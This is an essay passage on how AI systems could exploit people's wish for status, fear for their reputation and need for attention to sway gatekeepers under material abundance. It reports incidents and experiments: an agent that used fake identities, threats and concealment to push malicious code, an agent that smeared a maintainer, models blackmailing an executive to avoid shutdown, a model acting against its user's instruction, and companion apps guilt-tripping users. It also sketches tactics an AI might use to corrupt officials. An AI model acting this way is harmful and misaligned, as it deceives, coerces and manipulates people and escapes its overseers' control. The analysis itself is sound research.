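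Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict where economic value will go as AI makes production cheap. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. The cost of doing the task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of checking falls slowly because it takes human time and experience. As the gap grows, AI can do more and more work that is too expensive to check.

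Companies would then compete less on making things and more on showing that those things can be trusted. Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move to reliable data for checking AI's work, insurance against its mistakes, and trustworthy records of where things came from. They also expect people to keep some kinds of work whose value is hard to measure and rests on status, human connection and coordination.

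Provenance can matter for practical reasons or for status. A hospital wants to know who tested a drug because the drug might not work. A collector wants to know who painted a picture, even when a copy looks identical, because owning the original brings prestige. Better testing could give every hospital what it needs, but the collector's kind of scarcity is positional, and no amount of production would give every collector the original.

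The prediction comes from a theoretical model, not from data on what people in an abundant economy buy. It relies heavily on the assumption that checking AI's work will stay expensive. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because similar systems miss the same errors. That is plausible for judgements such as whether a substation is safe enough, but less so for mathematical proofs, which simple software can check step by step.

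If they are right, many more people would become gatekeepers. When a machine's work needs a human signature to be accepted, the person who signs becomes worth corrupting. A well-paid inspector of AI systems might not want more money but still want to be known as the best in the field.

### How an AI could use the wish for status

The most direct way is to give the clerk access, rank or credit. Businesses already sell rank, as the bank did, and some spies have wanted recognition as well as money. It is still conjecture that an AI system would use such rewards to corrupt an official. It could have an advantage over a human briber because it could do the work that earns the reward. For example, it might write a planning study that wins the clerk a professional prize, and later ask her to approve a substation.

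Someone trying to influence people could target those who want status most. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All*, narcissists care more about status than about getting along with people, and they have to keep working for it because rankings keep shifting. A system that read a hundred officials' messages might be able to pick out the most status-hungry, though how reliably is another open question.

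A second approach is to make someone seem admired. Anderson and Hildreth showed that invented esteem can affect people's feelings, because the ratings they gave their students were false. Only three students said they were suspicious. People also pay for social media followers, as Henderson mentions, so some will accept admiration they know is fake. An AI system could go further by running hundreds of accounts that praised the clerk's work and asked for her opinion. Because status depends on what people believe about a person's value, real colleagues might see the praise and respect her more. There is little evidence on whether such a campaign would work for long, or whether she would do anything improper to keep it going.

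The third approach is to advise people on how to rise. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, give a reason people might prefer to ask a machine for this advice. In five studies with 1,811 participants, people gave less status to those who seemed to want it, mainly because they saw them as selfish. In the first study, participants rated their respect for real co-workers on a scale from 1 to 7. The third of co-workers who seemed to want status most scored 4.46, compared with 4.93 for the third who seemed to want it least. The effect is modest, but it gives ambitious people a reason to avoid discussing their ambition at work.

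An AI assistant would then know something about the clerk that her colleagues don't. Shen and colleagues showed that assistants with hidden aims can shift the beliefs of people who ask them for everyday advice. It is conjecture that such assistants could also use career advice to lead someone to misuse a job. But suppose she asks how to become head of planning, and the assistant tells her that senior managers admire officials who approve big projects quickly. The advice might even be true. She would be unlikely to check it with a colleague, because she would have to admit she wants the job.

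## Reputation: blackmail, smears and exclusion

If an assistant's records show that the planning clerk wants her boss's job, they probably also contain more damaging information about her. Someone with access to them could offer to keep quiet if she signs. How far she would go to prevent disclosure depends on what she gets from her reputation, meaning what other people believe about her conduct and character.

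A good reputation helps people get jobs, loans, customers and housing. It also brings them company and respect, such as colleagues who invite them to lunch and neighbours who trust them with their children. Material abundance would make the economic benefits much less important, because people would have what they need whatever a former employer said about them, but it would not make others respect them or want their company.

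The two parts overlap. An engineer who loses her licence may miss the work itself as well as the salary, and someone in disgrace is unlikely to get one of the top jobs that stay scarce. Still, separating them helps show how much force a threat to someone's reputation would keep under abundance.

### The price of silence

Blackmail is a threat to reveal something unless the victim pays or does what the blackmailer wants. It is often legal to reveal the secret and legal to ask someone for money, yet it is a crime to combine the two. The law professor James Lindgren argued in 1984 that blackmailers do wrong by bargaining with leverage that belongs to somebody else. If a clerk hid a conviction from her employer, for example, the employer has an interest in knowing, and the blackmailer is using that interest for private gain.

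The price falls between what the blackmailer could get by revealing the secret (a newspaper might pay £5,000 for it) and what secrecy is worth to the victim. As with bribes, an AI system that had read her messages could probably judge that upper limit better than a human could, and ask for nearly all of it.

Suppose the clerk earns £30,000 a year and would lose her job if her conviction came out. Her next best job pays £20,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as in earlier sections, the material part of her loss is ln(30,000/20,000), or 0.41. Suppose also that losing people's company and respect would cost her 0.30, which is an invented number. The most she would pay each year to keep the secret is then

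x = Y × (1 − e^(−L))

where Y is her income and L is her total loss in wellbeing.

| Her situation | Material loss | Social loss | Most she would pay a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earns £30,000, exposure costs her the job | 0.41 | 0.30 | £15,200 |
| Has £30,000 whatever happens | 0 | 0.30 | £7,800 |
| Has £300,000 whatever happens | 0 | 0.30 | £77,800 |

Removing the material part of her loss cuts the total by more than half and halves what she would pay. But if she also becomes ten times richer, she would pay five times as much as today, even though exposure would hurt her less. Blackmailers who want money might therefore do better under abundance, if they still had a use for it.

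If the blackmailer wants her signature instead, she weighs the threatened loss against how much she dislikes signing. Suppose the guilt and risk of signing something seriously unsafe would be as bad for her as a loss of 0.5. She would sign to avoid a loss of 0.71 but not to avoid one of 0.30. If she only had to overlook a missing form, and this was as bad as a loss of 0.1, she would give in either way. On these numbers, abundance lets her refuse the worst demands but not the small ones.

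The social part might not stay at 0.30. If people worked less, their friends and clubs could become a larger part of their lives, so contempt would hurt them more. But if they didn't need a local job, they could more easily move away from people who despised them, although anyone in the new town could still look them up.

### Why paying does not end it

A blackmail victim who pays gets only a promise, whereas someone who pays a ransom for a stolen painting gets the painting back. The secret is as damaging after the payment as before it. If the clerk pays £5,000 four times, she has £20,000 less and the blackmailer can still make the same threat.

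Paying a blackmailer makes sense only if it lowers the chance of exposure. If that chance is 60 per cent when the victim refuses and 40 per cent when she pays, paying prevents only a third of her expected loss from exposure. The risk after a refusal may also be lower than she fears. A blackmailer who publishes the secret has nothing left to sell and gives the police a lead, so his main reason to publish is to frighten other victims.

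An AI system that blackmailed thousands of people under one name would have a reason to carry out its threats against those who refused to pay, because other victims would then take its threats more seriously. It would also have a reason to keep its promises, as some ransomware gangs have tried to do, because people are more likely to pay a blackmailer known to leave payers alone. Doing both would make paying more sensible for each victim, and so make blackmail more profitable.

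A victim can also end the threat by revealing the secret first. In February 2019 Jeff Bezos, then the richest person in the world, published emails from the company that owned the *National Enquirer*. The company had proposed not to publish intimate photographs of him if he stated publicly that he had no basis for calling its coverage politically motivated. It said it had acted lawfully. Nobody could have threatened Bezos with poverty, and the emails asked for a statement, not money. His case shows that a very rich person can be a target and can refuse. It can't show how often rich people give in, because victims who do so rarely publish the emails. (Few of the American spies described earlier acted under coercion, but that record covers only people who were caught.)

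### Exclusion hurts even when it pays

Psychologists have studied a mild form of social exclusion with a computer game called Cyberball. A participant plays catch online with what seem to be two other people, though a program usually controls both. Included participants get about a third of the throws, while excluded participants typically get one or two at the start and then none.

In *When Inclusion Costs and Ostracism Pays, Ostracism Still Hurts* (2006), Ilja van Beest and Kipling Williams added money to the game. In one version, players earned money each time they caught the ball. In the other, they lost money with each catch, so excluded players ended up with more money than included ones. In both versions, excluded players reported lower mood, lower self-esteem, and less sense of belonging, control and mattering to others than included players did.

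The basic effect of exclusion has held up well. Chris Hartgerink and colleagues combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants in 2015 and found an average effect of about 1.4 standard deviations, so the typical excluded player feels worse than about nine in ten included players. Other experiments found that exclusion hurt even when participants believed the other players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, or knew they were playing with a computer. People may therefore mind being ignored by an AI system even if they don't like it, respect it or think it is human.

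These experiments mostly measure distress just after a game of a few minutes, and people usually recover soon. The sums were also small. In *A Penny for Your Pain?* (2013), Gert-Jan Lelieveld and colleagues varied how much excluded players received and found that enough money did reduce the hurt. The 2006 result therefore shows that a small gain doesn't cancel the pain of exclusion, but not what a large one would do. However, players in these experiments received the money as compensation for being excluded. Under general abundance, the people excluding them would be just as rich, so the excluded would have no such compensation.

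### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model put social pressure on a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, testers ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving AI agents tasks such as finding protected data on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

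In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept), created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It replied to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

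The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 offered the maintainer no money. Complaints like the one Constantin quotes appeal to a reviewer's wish to be fair, and to look fair to everyone reading the discussion, and a higher income would not weaken that wish. The maintainer also has a reputation that took years to build under one name. The fear of a bad reputation keeps many people honest, but it can't do that for an agent that can take a new name as soon as people stop trusting the old one.

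UK AISI says its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. But nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and it sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed.

One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers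 also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. Anthropic's later models almost never did, but they also showed suspicion that their alignment was being tested much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning usually described the simulation's responses as fabricated.

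### An AI agent's attack on a volunteer

The best-documented attack by an AI agent on someone's reputation targeted an unpaid volunteer. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each change to take part in submitting it. In February 2026, the agent responded by publishing a hit piece about him, which he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

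The agent searched for information about him and published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Some of the details were invented. The post also left out that matplotlib had reserved this task for beginners, to help them learn.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. The operator had mostly sent the agent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human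 wrote the post or generated it by prompting an AI in an ordinary chat. He notes that the operator's account, including the file, could be made up.

The post didn't get the code accepted, and the agent later apologised. But Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that it later admitted AI had fabricated.

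Shambaugh wondered what would happen if the HR department at his next job asked ChatGPT to review his application and it found the post. Abundance would make this worry less serious, because it concerns the material consequences of a damaged reputation. But abundance would not help with the strangers who now thought he was a bigot, or with the time he spent answering them.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. If so, it was a clumsy attempt, because a smear does its damage before the target can give in, and giving in may not undo it. The smear might work better on other maintainers who read about it, since they could approve a doubtful change to avoid the same treatment. There is no evidence yet of how often that happens.

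A commenter on Shambaugh's post noted that a person who blackmails someone risks prison, but a person whose agent does it without instructions may not have committed the crime, because blackmail requires intent. In Becker's terms, this lowers the chance of punishment for running a careless agent. Some people might also set one up on purpose and then deny responsibility.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

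Shambaugh called blackmail by AI a known theoretical issue, referring to experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. In the best-known one, an AI agent managed email for an invented company. The agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent.

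The researchers designed the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test. The experiment did show that a model could find a secret in the course of its normal work, identify it as leverage and write a usable threat. The agent used the threat to seek something only the executive could give, and his salary played no part.

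These results are now mostly of historical interest. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In newer simulations with models from six companies, they found other kinds of misconduct.

One of these simulations involves exposure without blackmail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, an invented founder. He was closing his company and had moved $35,000 of its money to himself. In some runs, the model helped him hide this from investors. In another run, it sent the investors his misleading figures, then found stronger evidence and passed facts from his files to a lawyer. After Marcus told it to stop, it warned the investors not to rely on the figures.

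The warning may well have helped the investors, and the model made no demand in return. But someone with a secret would also have to worry about such an assistant, and couldn't pay it to keep quiet. As people hand over more of their correspondence and records to AI agents, even rich people's reputations come to depend more on how those agents treat what they find.

### Sextortion

Blackmailers already use the social part of reputation by itself. In a common form of sextortion, someone poses as a girl on social media, persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture, and threatens to share it with his family and friends unless he pays. The FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security received over 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023, involving at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 suicides. In a 2024 analysis by the child-safety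 group Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, 90 per cent of the victims were boys aged 14 to 17.

Most of these boys have no career to lose, and their parents would go on feeding and housing them if the picture came out. They are therefore close to the second row of the table, where the material loss is zero. The threat still frightens many of them enough to pay, and some have died. Teenagers may fear shame more than adults do and be worse at seeing that it will pass, so the clerk would probably react less strongly. Even so, the boys' reactions are strong evidence that a threat can have great power over people without endangering their livelihood.

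Paying blackmailers can lead to further demands. Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, sent his blackmailers $300 in March 2022. They demanded more, and he killed himself within hours.

The National Center received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in the first half of 2025, up from 13,842 in the same months of 2024. Part of the rise may come from a 2024 law that made online platforms report more of what they find. Adults are victims too. Nicola Henry, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, and 14.5 per cent said that someone had threatened to share intimate images of them.

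Blackmailers no longer need a real sexual image of their victim. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs from social media into fake sexual images and using them for extortion. In the ten-country survey, 2.2 per cent of adults said someone had made or shared fake pornography of them. When Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, 6 per cent said they had been the subject of a fake nude. Both surveys would miss anyone who didn't know the images existed.

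### If anything can be faked

Fakes might eventually make blackmail harder. Once everyone knows that software can produce a convincing video of anybody doing anything, a victim can claim that a genuine video is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019. They were worried about politicians escaping blame for real misconduct, but the same doubt would protect blackmail victims. If the share of compromising videos that are genuine fell from nine in ten to one in ten, a stranger would have good reason to believe a victim's denial.

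Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this kind of denial in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments predate today's most convincing AI video, so denials might work better now.

A false video can also do harm without convincing anyone. An employer choosing between two equally good applicants has a reason to avoid the one shown in a damaging video, even if the employer doubts that the video is real. Parents choosing a babysitter would probably do the same, even if nobody needed a job. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, people warned that a video was a deepfake still let it influence their judgement of the person in it, including some who believed the warning.

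The humiliation may not depend on belief either. In 2018, opponents of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread a fake pornographic video of her. She knew it was false and said so, but she wrote afterwards that she had become much more cautious about what she posted online and had censored herself.

Easily made fakes also widen the pool of victims, because a blackmailer no longer has to find someone with a secret. As Shambaugh puts it, "Living a life above reproach will not defend you." If public doubt made each accusation a fifth as damaging while AI made accusations ten times as common, the total harm would double.

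Denial works best on people who know little about the victim. The clerk's husband may remember that she was away that weekend, and her oldest friend may recognise the room in the video. People who know her well can often spot a false denial as well as a fake, and they are usually the people whose company she would most hate to lose.

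## Attention, free time and AI companionship

Attention can mean the notice and care the clerk gets from her husband and her oldest friend, or the limited time and focus she gives to a planning application or a television programme. An AI system can exploit either kind, by competing for the attention she gives or by supplying the attention she wants and then asking for something in return.

### The attention people give

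The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained in 1971 that plentiful information makes this first kind of attention scarce because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. He concluded that a new computer system reduces the demands on attention in an organisation only if it takes in more information than it sends out.

Suppose the clerk has two hours a day for applications and spends ten minutes on each, so she reads twelve. If AI lets developers send her 120, she can spend one minute on each or ignore 108 of them. A higher salary would not give her more hours in the day. She could have an AI assistant read the applications first and pass on the best twelve, which would meet Simon's condition. But she would depend on the assistant's choices, and a developer who could influence the assistant could get his application into the twelve without persuading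 her that it belonged there.

Abundance would give people more free time, and so more attention for things other than work. The best experimental evidence on how they might use that time comes from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), an OpenResearch study of 3,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40. Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and paid the others $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

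People who received it worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Participants used a phone app to record what they did, and who they were with, on randomly chosen days. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time people spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves. They found no clear change in the time people spent with friends, with children or alone.

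Lottery winners also tend to work somewhat less. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that American winners' households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, compared with 29 cents in the OpenResearch experiment. Earlier lottery studies in Sweden and the United States found smaller reductions. These figures measure how much work people choose to give up when they get more money. Under material abundance, people might have far more free time than these figures imply, because AI would do their jobs whether or not they wanted to stop working.

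Recessions give some idea of what people do when they suddenly work less. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis estimated from American time diaries for 2003 to 2010 that people spent about half of the working hours they lost in downturns on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30 per cent on housework and similar tasks. People who have just lost a job are short of money and often miserable, so people with secure incomes may behave differently. But the American government's time-use survey suggests that employed people have similar habits. In 2023, the average American aged 15 or over watched 2.7 hours of television a day and spent about 35 minutes socialising.

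If those habits lasted, people would spend much of the time freed by abundance looking at screens, and whoever chose what they saw would have more hours to influence them. That influence might not grow in proportion to the hours, since most political advertisements barely persuade anyone. The extra time matters more if people spend it talking with something that responds to them.

### Does money make people less lonely?

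Loneliness is more common among poor people. When AARP surveyed Americans aged 45 and over in 2018, about half of those with incomes below $25,000 were lonely, compared with 35 per cent of the whole sample. But illness, divorce and unemployment can make people both poor and lonely, so the gap doesn't show that money would reduce loneliness.

Money could give people more company or less. It pays for train fares and restaurant meals with friends, but it also lets people buy help they would otherwise get from each other. For example, a parent who can afford a childminder has less reason to know the neighbours.

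Costa Font and Powdthavee (2021), in *Does Money Strengthen Our Social Ties?*, found signs that money both strengthened and weakened social ties among British lottery winners. People who won more were more likely to meet friends on most days and less likely to talk to neighbours on most days. They also named fewer people who would listen to them, comfort them or help in a crisis. However, the average win was £217, and the results depended on a few large ones. Only 28 of the 16,592 wins in the data were worth £10,000 or more. The study measured contact and support rather than loneliness, and someone who sees friends every day can still be lonely.

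The OpenResearch experiment gave people much more than £217. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Income Affect Health?* that the payments greatly reduced stress and distress in the first year, but the benefit had gone by the second. The data rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations over the three years, a tiny amount. Mental health and loneliness are different, but a large and lasting fall in loneliness would probably have improved mental health. As with crime, most of the difference in loneliness between rich and poor adults therefore seems to come from something other than their current income.

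### Four weeks with a friendly model

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many people also use ordinary assistants this way. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) then had these adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary only how much the chatbot behaved like a companion, they found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's model Llama 3.1 that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, describing feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern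 while the model was writing made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five doses of the pattern, and to either emotional or political topics.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm versions' lead over cold ones |
| --- | --- |
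| How engaging the first conversation was | 11 points |
| How engaging the twentieth conversation was | 4 points |
| How helpful the conversations were | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

Over the month, participants enjoyed the warm versions less and slowly came to like the cold ones more. Yet they also grew sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions. The researchers compare this to the distinction between liking and wanting in addiction research. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, with roughly one extra case for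 every 11 people.

The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for participants' social or emotional health, whichever version they used. Those who talked about emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics.

"Addiction" is too strong a word for what happened to most of these people. Another 45 per cent came to both like and want the AI more, which is how people usually respond to something they enjoy. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and many people are a little sad when a pleasure ends. However, Llama 3.1 was far weaker than today's best models, which may stay interesting for longer. People also like companions they choose more than a chatbot that a researcher assigns, and many use their chosen companions for years.

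Emerson's theory of power implies that attachment could give a company power over its users, because the company could threaten to withdraw a companion they depended on. Users of the app Replika reacted with something like grief when it removed erotic role-play from their companions. Kirk and colleagues found that giving some participants a model that remembered earlier chats made little difference to their attachment over four weeks, though a companion that remembers years of conversations might be especially hard to replace.

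Participants were also comfortable telling the AI personal things, rating this 68 on average across all versions, well above the other signs of attachment. Someone who controlled a gatekeeper's AI companion might therefore learn what she wanted and what she needed to keep secret.

### Flattery and friends

Chatbots often give users approval as well as company. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them more than they deserve. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models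 sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who got flattery felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they had been right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or try to put things right. The researchers measured what people said they would do, so some may have apologised anyway. In another experiment, they attributed identical replies to either an AI or a person, and the effect was the same.

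Some of the same researchers then ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Most participants discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, and the rest used no AI. By the end, those with the flattering model felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. This group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral-model group.

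That is a small difference, and users of the flattering model spent just as much time with other people. But it matters because blunt friends can help protect people from manipulation. If an AI system encouraged the clerk to approve a substation without a new inspection, a blunt friend might be the first to tell her it was a bad idea. She would welcome that bluntness less if she had got used to easier conversations. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked to a flattering model expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

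Competition between AI companies would probably protect people less from flattery than from threats. When 500 people tried three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 55 per cent chose to keep talking to the flattering one. Companies competing for these customers have a reason to build models that flatter them.

### Apps that discourage people from leaving

Some companion apps also try to keep users from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or mentioning a selfie the user might like to see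 first. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did not use these tactics, so companion apps can work without them.

The researchers then tried such replies on 3,300 American adults, who engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as people who got an ordinary farewell. People normally write very little after saying goodbye, so the increase is less dramatic than the multiple suggests. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The four-week study found a similar gap between liking and wanting, but here it appeared within minutes.

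These tactics can also drive customers away. People who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. Making people curious is less likely to put them off, so that tactic may keep working for longer.

The tactics would probably work better on someone with no commitments to keep, but De Freitas and colleagues did not compare people with more and less free time. A person who has to get up at six for work has a good reason to ignore one more message at midnight, and abundance might remove that reason.

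### A simulated romance scam

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Much of this work takes place in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many workers are victims of human trafficking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations and tested whether an AI could do the trust-building part of the job.

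The experiment lasted a week. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat on WhatsApp with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was in fact an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent split its messages into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. Both partners tried to build a friendship, using methods from scammers' manuals but without romance. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

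Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. About ten of the 22 volunteers (46 per cent) installed the app the AI recommended, compared with about four (18 per cent) for the human partner. One volunteer called the AI a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

The study is too small to show how large the AI's advantage is, and the comparison was not quite fair. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app. Agreeing to try a free app is also much easier than handing over one's savings. The test is more realistic for gatekeepers, though, because someone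 who wanted to get into the planning office's computers might ask the clerk to install an app on her work phone.

According to the interviews, scammers question people early on and drop those who seem unpromising, because courting a target takes so long. They look for money, which they judge from a person's job and way of life, and for signs that the person is easy to manipulate, such as loneliness and a lack of scepticism. Suppose 30 per cent of people have enough money to interest a scammer, 20 per cent are lonely enough, and the two are unrelated. Then 6 per cent of people are suitable targets. If abundance gave everyone enough money, the share would rise to 20 per cent. The real increase could be larger, because lonely people are more often poor and scammers currently pass over some of them for that reason.

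As with other kinds of fraud, cheap AI conversation could make the screening unnecessary. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated operation. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than using AI to run the conversations. The price of AI has fallen further since then.

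### Would people with time and money choose each other?

Free time and secure incomes could reduce people's need for AI companionship by letting them spend more time with each other. Unlike rank, company can increase for everyone at once, because two friends who spend an hour together each give and receive an hour of attention. If AI shortened everyone's working week by 20 hours, everyone could have up to 20 more hours of company without anyone having less.

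The argument also suggests that experiments like OpenResearch's understate the effects of general abundance. Someone who cuts their hours when others don't gets free time while their friends are at work. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that weekends improve how unemployed Americans feel almost as much as they do for workers, even though the unemployed have every day free, largely because other people are available then. If everyone had more free time at once, weekdays might bring some of the same benefit.

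But people would have to use the time that way, and recent history is not encouraging. According to Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie's analysis of American time diaries, the average person spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 34 minutes in 2019, before the pandemic reduced it further. Americans became richer over those years, so a society can get richer while its members see less of each other. Wealth may not have caused the decline, and smartphones are an obvious alternative explanation.

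Someone whose job disappears loses daily contact with colleagues and has to find company elsewhere, which is easier for people who already have friends. Paying for company would not solve this for everyone. A rich widower can hire a companion because the companion needs the wages. If nobody needed wages, he would have to offer much more or find someone who wanted to spend time with him.

AI companionship costs very little and takes almost no effort, which would draw people to it even if their incomes stayed the same. Much of the growth in this vulnerability may therefore come from AI itself, while abundance gives people more free time for it.

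AI companions seem to replace friends for some users and fill a gap for others. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which companions eased loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, which especially helped isolated people. It also describes evidence that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly for people with little support from others, so the people who benefit most from a companion are also the most at risk.

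*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study did not randomly assign companionship use, so a bad year could have caused both the use and the lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the missing users, but such adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

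On this evidence, people with friends would probably be about as well protected under abundance as they are now, or better protected if their friends also had more free time. Isolated people could become more vulnerable, since they would have more time to fill and more for a scammer to take. Some gatekeepers are also isolated. A volunteer who maintains an important piece of software alone may see few other people who care about the work, and an AI system could show a flattering interest in every detail of it.

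### What companion-chatbot laws cover

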